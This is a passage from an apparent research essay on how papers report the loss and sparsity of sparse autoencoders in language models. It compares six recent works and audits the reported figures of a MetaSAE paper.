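- Every site replaced, and whether the replacements ran together. This prevents a reader from mistaking a set of single-layer results for a result about the whole model.
- The number of features active per token and the total number of features. Without these, a reader can't rule out an SAE that simply copies its input.
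- The loss of a matched smaller model on the same text, or a compute fraction with an error range and the method behind it. A reader can then judge whether the gap is large for this model.

Excluding even a few tokens can change the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows this for reconstruction error rather than loss. At layer 30 of one model, dropping the most extreme 0.82% of activations raises the variance an SAE leaves unexplained from 7.4% to 28.4%. McDougall and colleagues exclude padding and the markers at the start and end of each text from their averages, and they state this, so others can do the same.

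Active features are also hard to count consistently across methods. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, while a subcomponent in Bushnaq and colleagues' method belongs to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods using three counts, including the total number of active parameters. Researchers who compare different kinds of explanation should at least state what they counted.

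None of this takes much space. A nearly complete report on one of Mendoza-Smith's SAEs fits in three sentences:

An ordinary SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 64 of its 6,144 features active, raises the loss from 2.96 to 3.45 nats on 1,000 Pile sequences of 128 tokens. Zeroing the same site raises it to 11.96 nats, so the SAE recovers 94.6% of the loss. However, the loss with the SAE is about the same as that of the smaller, unmodified Pythia-70M, which is 3.44 nats.

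All of these figures come from the paper or follow from its numbers. The paper reports Pythia-70M's loss because it also tests SAEs in that model, but the loss works as a sibling baseline too. An SAE that recovers 94.6% of the loss removes essentially all of the larger model's advantage over Pythia-70M. This SAE was trained on only 200,000 tokens, so a better one could probably do much better. The standard error between training runs is below 1 percentage point, but that can still mean an error of up to 0.09 nats, so the result is best read as an approximate tie with Pythia-70M.

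### What recent papers give

The table covers six works from 2025 and 2026. "No" means that the paper's text and tables don't give the figure.

| Work | Original loss | Loss with the explanation | Floor loss | Active per token | Smaller model or compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Yes | Increase, in a plot | Zeroed MLP, in a plot | 32 features | Matching checkpoints, at 10–25% of training |
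| McDougall and colleagues | No | Increase, in a plot | No | Targets of 10 to 150 features | No |
| Levinson | Yes | Increase, in nats and per cent | No | 64 features | No |
| Mendoza-Smith | In the appendix | As a percentage | Zero ablation, in the appendix | 64 features in the main results | No comparison, but two Pythia sizes |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Zeroed MLPs, in a plot | 205 subcomponents | 8–82% of pretraining compute |
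| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes | Increase, in nats | No | At most 64 features in the nine-model comparison, 32 to 100 in other tests | No comparison, but several Pythia and Gemma sizes |

Sparsity is the only item that all six papers report, though six papers aren't a representative sample. Only two express the increase in loss as an equivalent amount of training, and both use the original model's checkpoints to do it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could find only one other result to compare with theirs because so few papers report pretraining compute recovered.

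Evaluation size also varies a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses between 17,000 and 18,100 predictions for the models in its Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma comparisons, while *Gemma Scope 2* uses 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Levinson gives the dataset and context length but not the number of tokens used to compute the loss figures.

Mendoza-Smith's paper shows why it matters where the numbers appear. Its abstract highlights the compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B that keeps 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered. The appendix gives an original loss of 2.29 nats and a zero-ablation loss of 15.98, which is enough to convert both scores:

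| SAE at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B | Loss recovered | Remaining gap (nats) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.23 | 8.0% |
| Most compressed | 82.8% | 2.35 | 1.0% |

The compressed SAE adds ten times as much loss as the ordinary one. The 84% figure is correct, and the paper, to its credit, publishes the losses needed to interpret it, but someone who read only the abstract would not know that the difference was so large.

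*Gemma Scope 2* reports the increase in loss, which is more useful than a percentage, but it doesn't give the original loss or a smaller model's loss for comparison. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. They also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to match the model's predictions directly, so a lower loss for those SAEs partly reflects their training objective.

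The missing figures would take little compute to add. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and running each unmodified model on the same 2.1 million tokens would give every SAE in the collection a set of models from the same family to compare against. The weights are public, so anyone can do this, but they would need text similar to Gemma's own training data, which McDougall and colleagues used for most of their evaluations.

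Other papers report useful details about how they measured loss. *Tree SAE* (2026) states that each of its substituted losses is an average over 128,000 tokens. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports the increase in GPT-2 small's loss on two corpora, so a reader can see whether the increase depends on the text.

### An audit of MetaSAEs

A single SAE feature can mix unrelated meanings. One of Levinson's features was active for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". To discourage this, Levinson trains a second, smaller SAE alongside the first. The second SAE is trained to rebuild each feature's direction from a shared set of 1,800 directions, and the first is penalized for every feature that is easy to rebuild. Levinson compares this "joint" SAE with a "solo" SAE trained without the penalty.

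Both SAEs are applied to the residual stream at layer 20 of 36 in GPT-2 large. Each has 20,480 features, with an average of 64 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a web-text dataset. The paper claims that joint training produces cleaner features but modestly increases loss. Because the comparison is between two methods at one layer, the loss gaps in nats are the right numbers to check.

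**Recovering the losses.** The paper gives an original loss of 3.47 nats, an increase of 0.087 nats for the solo SAE and an increase of 3.1% for the joint one. Multiplying 3.47 by 3.1% gives the missing gap:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Remaining gap (nats) | Gap as a share of the original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 3.47 | 0 | 0% |
| With the solo SAE | 3.557 | 0.087 | 2.5% |
| With the joint SAE | 3.578 | 0.108 | 3.1% |

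The paper describes the joint SAE's extra loss as 0.6 percentage points, or about 0.02 nats. That is small, but it means the joint SAE adds roughly a quarter more loss than the solo one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the figures are rounded and one table caption puts the solo SAE's overhead at 2.4% instead of 2.5%. A milder version of the penalty raises the loss by 2.7%, or 0.094 nats, which is only about 8% more than the solo SAE adds. The paper recommends this version to readers who care about the loss.

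Dividing by the original loss makes it hard to compare models, as the paper's second experiment shows. The solo SAE adds 0.160 nats in Gemma-2-9B, almost twice as much as in GPT-2 large, but its overhead is lower, at 2.2%, because the paper reports an original loss of 7.12 nats for Gemma.

That loss looks wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured 2.884 nats for the same model. The two papers used different text, but a loss of 7.12 is about what a unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, gets on the Pile. A 9-billion-parameter model should do far better than that on ordinary web pages. One possible cause is a missing start-of-text token, which can badly disrupt some models. The Gemma percentages aren't usable until someone explains the original loss. If the original loss were 2.884 nats and the gap stayed the same, the overhead would be 5.6%, but the gap might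 also change because the SAE would receive different activations.

The paper gives no floor loss, so readers can't calculate the usual loss-recovered score. If we used the loss from a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary as the floor, the solo SAE would score 98.8% and the joint SAE 98.5%. These scores would make the two SAEs look almost identical, so the paper was right to report the gap instead.

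The published numbers don't allow a comparison with a smaller model either, but one would be easy to run. GPT-2 Medium has the same tokenizer and training data as GPT-2 Large. If its loss on the same FineWeb text is above 3.578 nats, GPT-2 Large still has the lower loss with either SAE in place. A comparison with an earlier checkpoint isn't possible because OpenAI hasn't released checkpoints from GPT-2's training.

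Compute figures from a scaling law look more precise than they are. The three published fits put the solo SAE at 73–75% of GPT-2 large's compute and the joint SAE at 68–70%. They agree because 3.47 nats is far above the irreducible loss in all three. But much of that loss may come from the short context and from differences between FineWeb and GPT-2's training text, which more compute of the same kind wouldn't remove. If the irreducible loss on this test were 2.8 nats instead of 1.69, the original Chinchilla fit would give 45% for the solo SAE. With a range this wide, it is better to report no compute figure than one based on a published scaling law.

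The difference between the two SAEs is only 0.02 nats, and the paper gives neither an error bar nor a token count for it. Sampling error would be easy to control. If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, 10,000 independent tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.005. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Levinson trained four more solo SAEs to see how much their features varied, and publishing those SAEs' losses would have shown whether 0.02 nats is more than chance.

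The benefit of joint training may also be smaller when compared with those four SAEs. The paper reports that joint training reduces co-occurrence, a measure of how strongly features tend to be active together, by 7.5% from the solo SAE's 0.00227, which puts the joint SAE at about 0.00210. But the four extra solo SAEs average about 0.00215, so the reduction relative to them is only around 2%, unless the paper measured them differently. The automated interpretability score also improves, from 0.230 to 0.248, which is separate evidence that joint training helps.

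In one comparison on GPT-2 large, joint training added about 0.02 nats to an existing loss gap of 0.087. This supports a narrow version of the claim that the increase is modest, for someone who wants cleaner features and can accept a slightly worse reconstruction. The numbers don't show how much of GPT-2 large either SAE explains, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The paper does suggest that cleaner features would help with detecting misaligned behavior and steering models. Testing that would require running both SAEs on such a task, where a difference of 0.02 nats in average loss might not matter.
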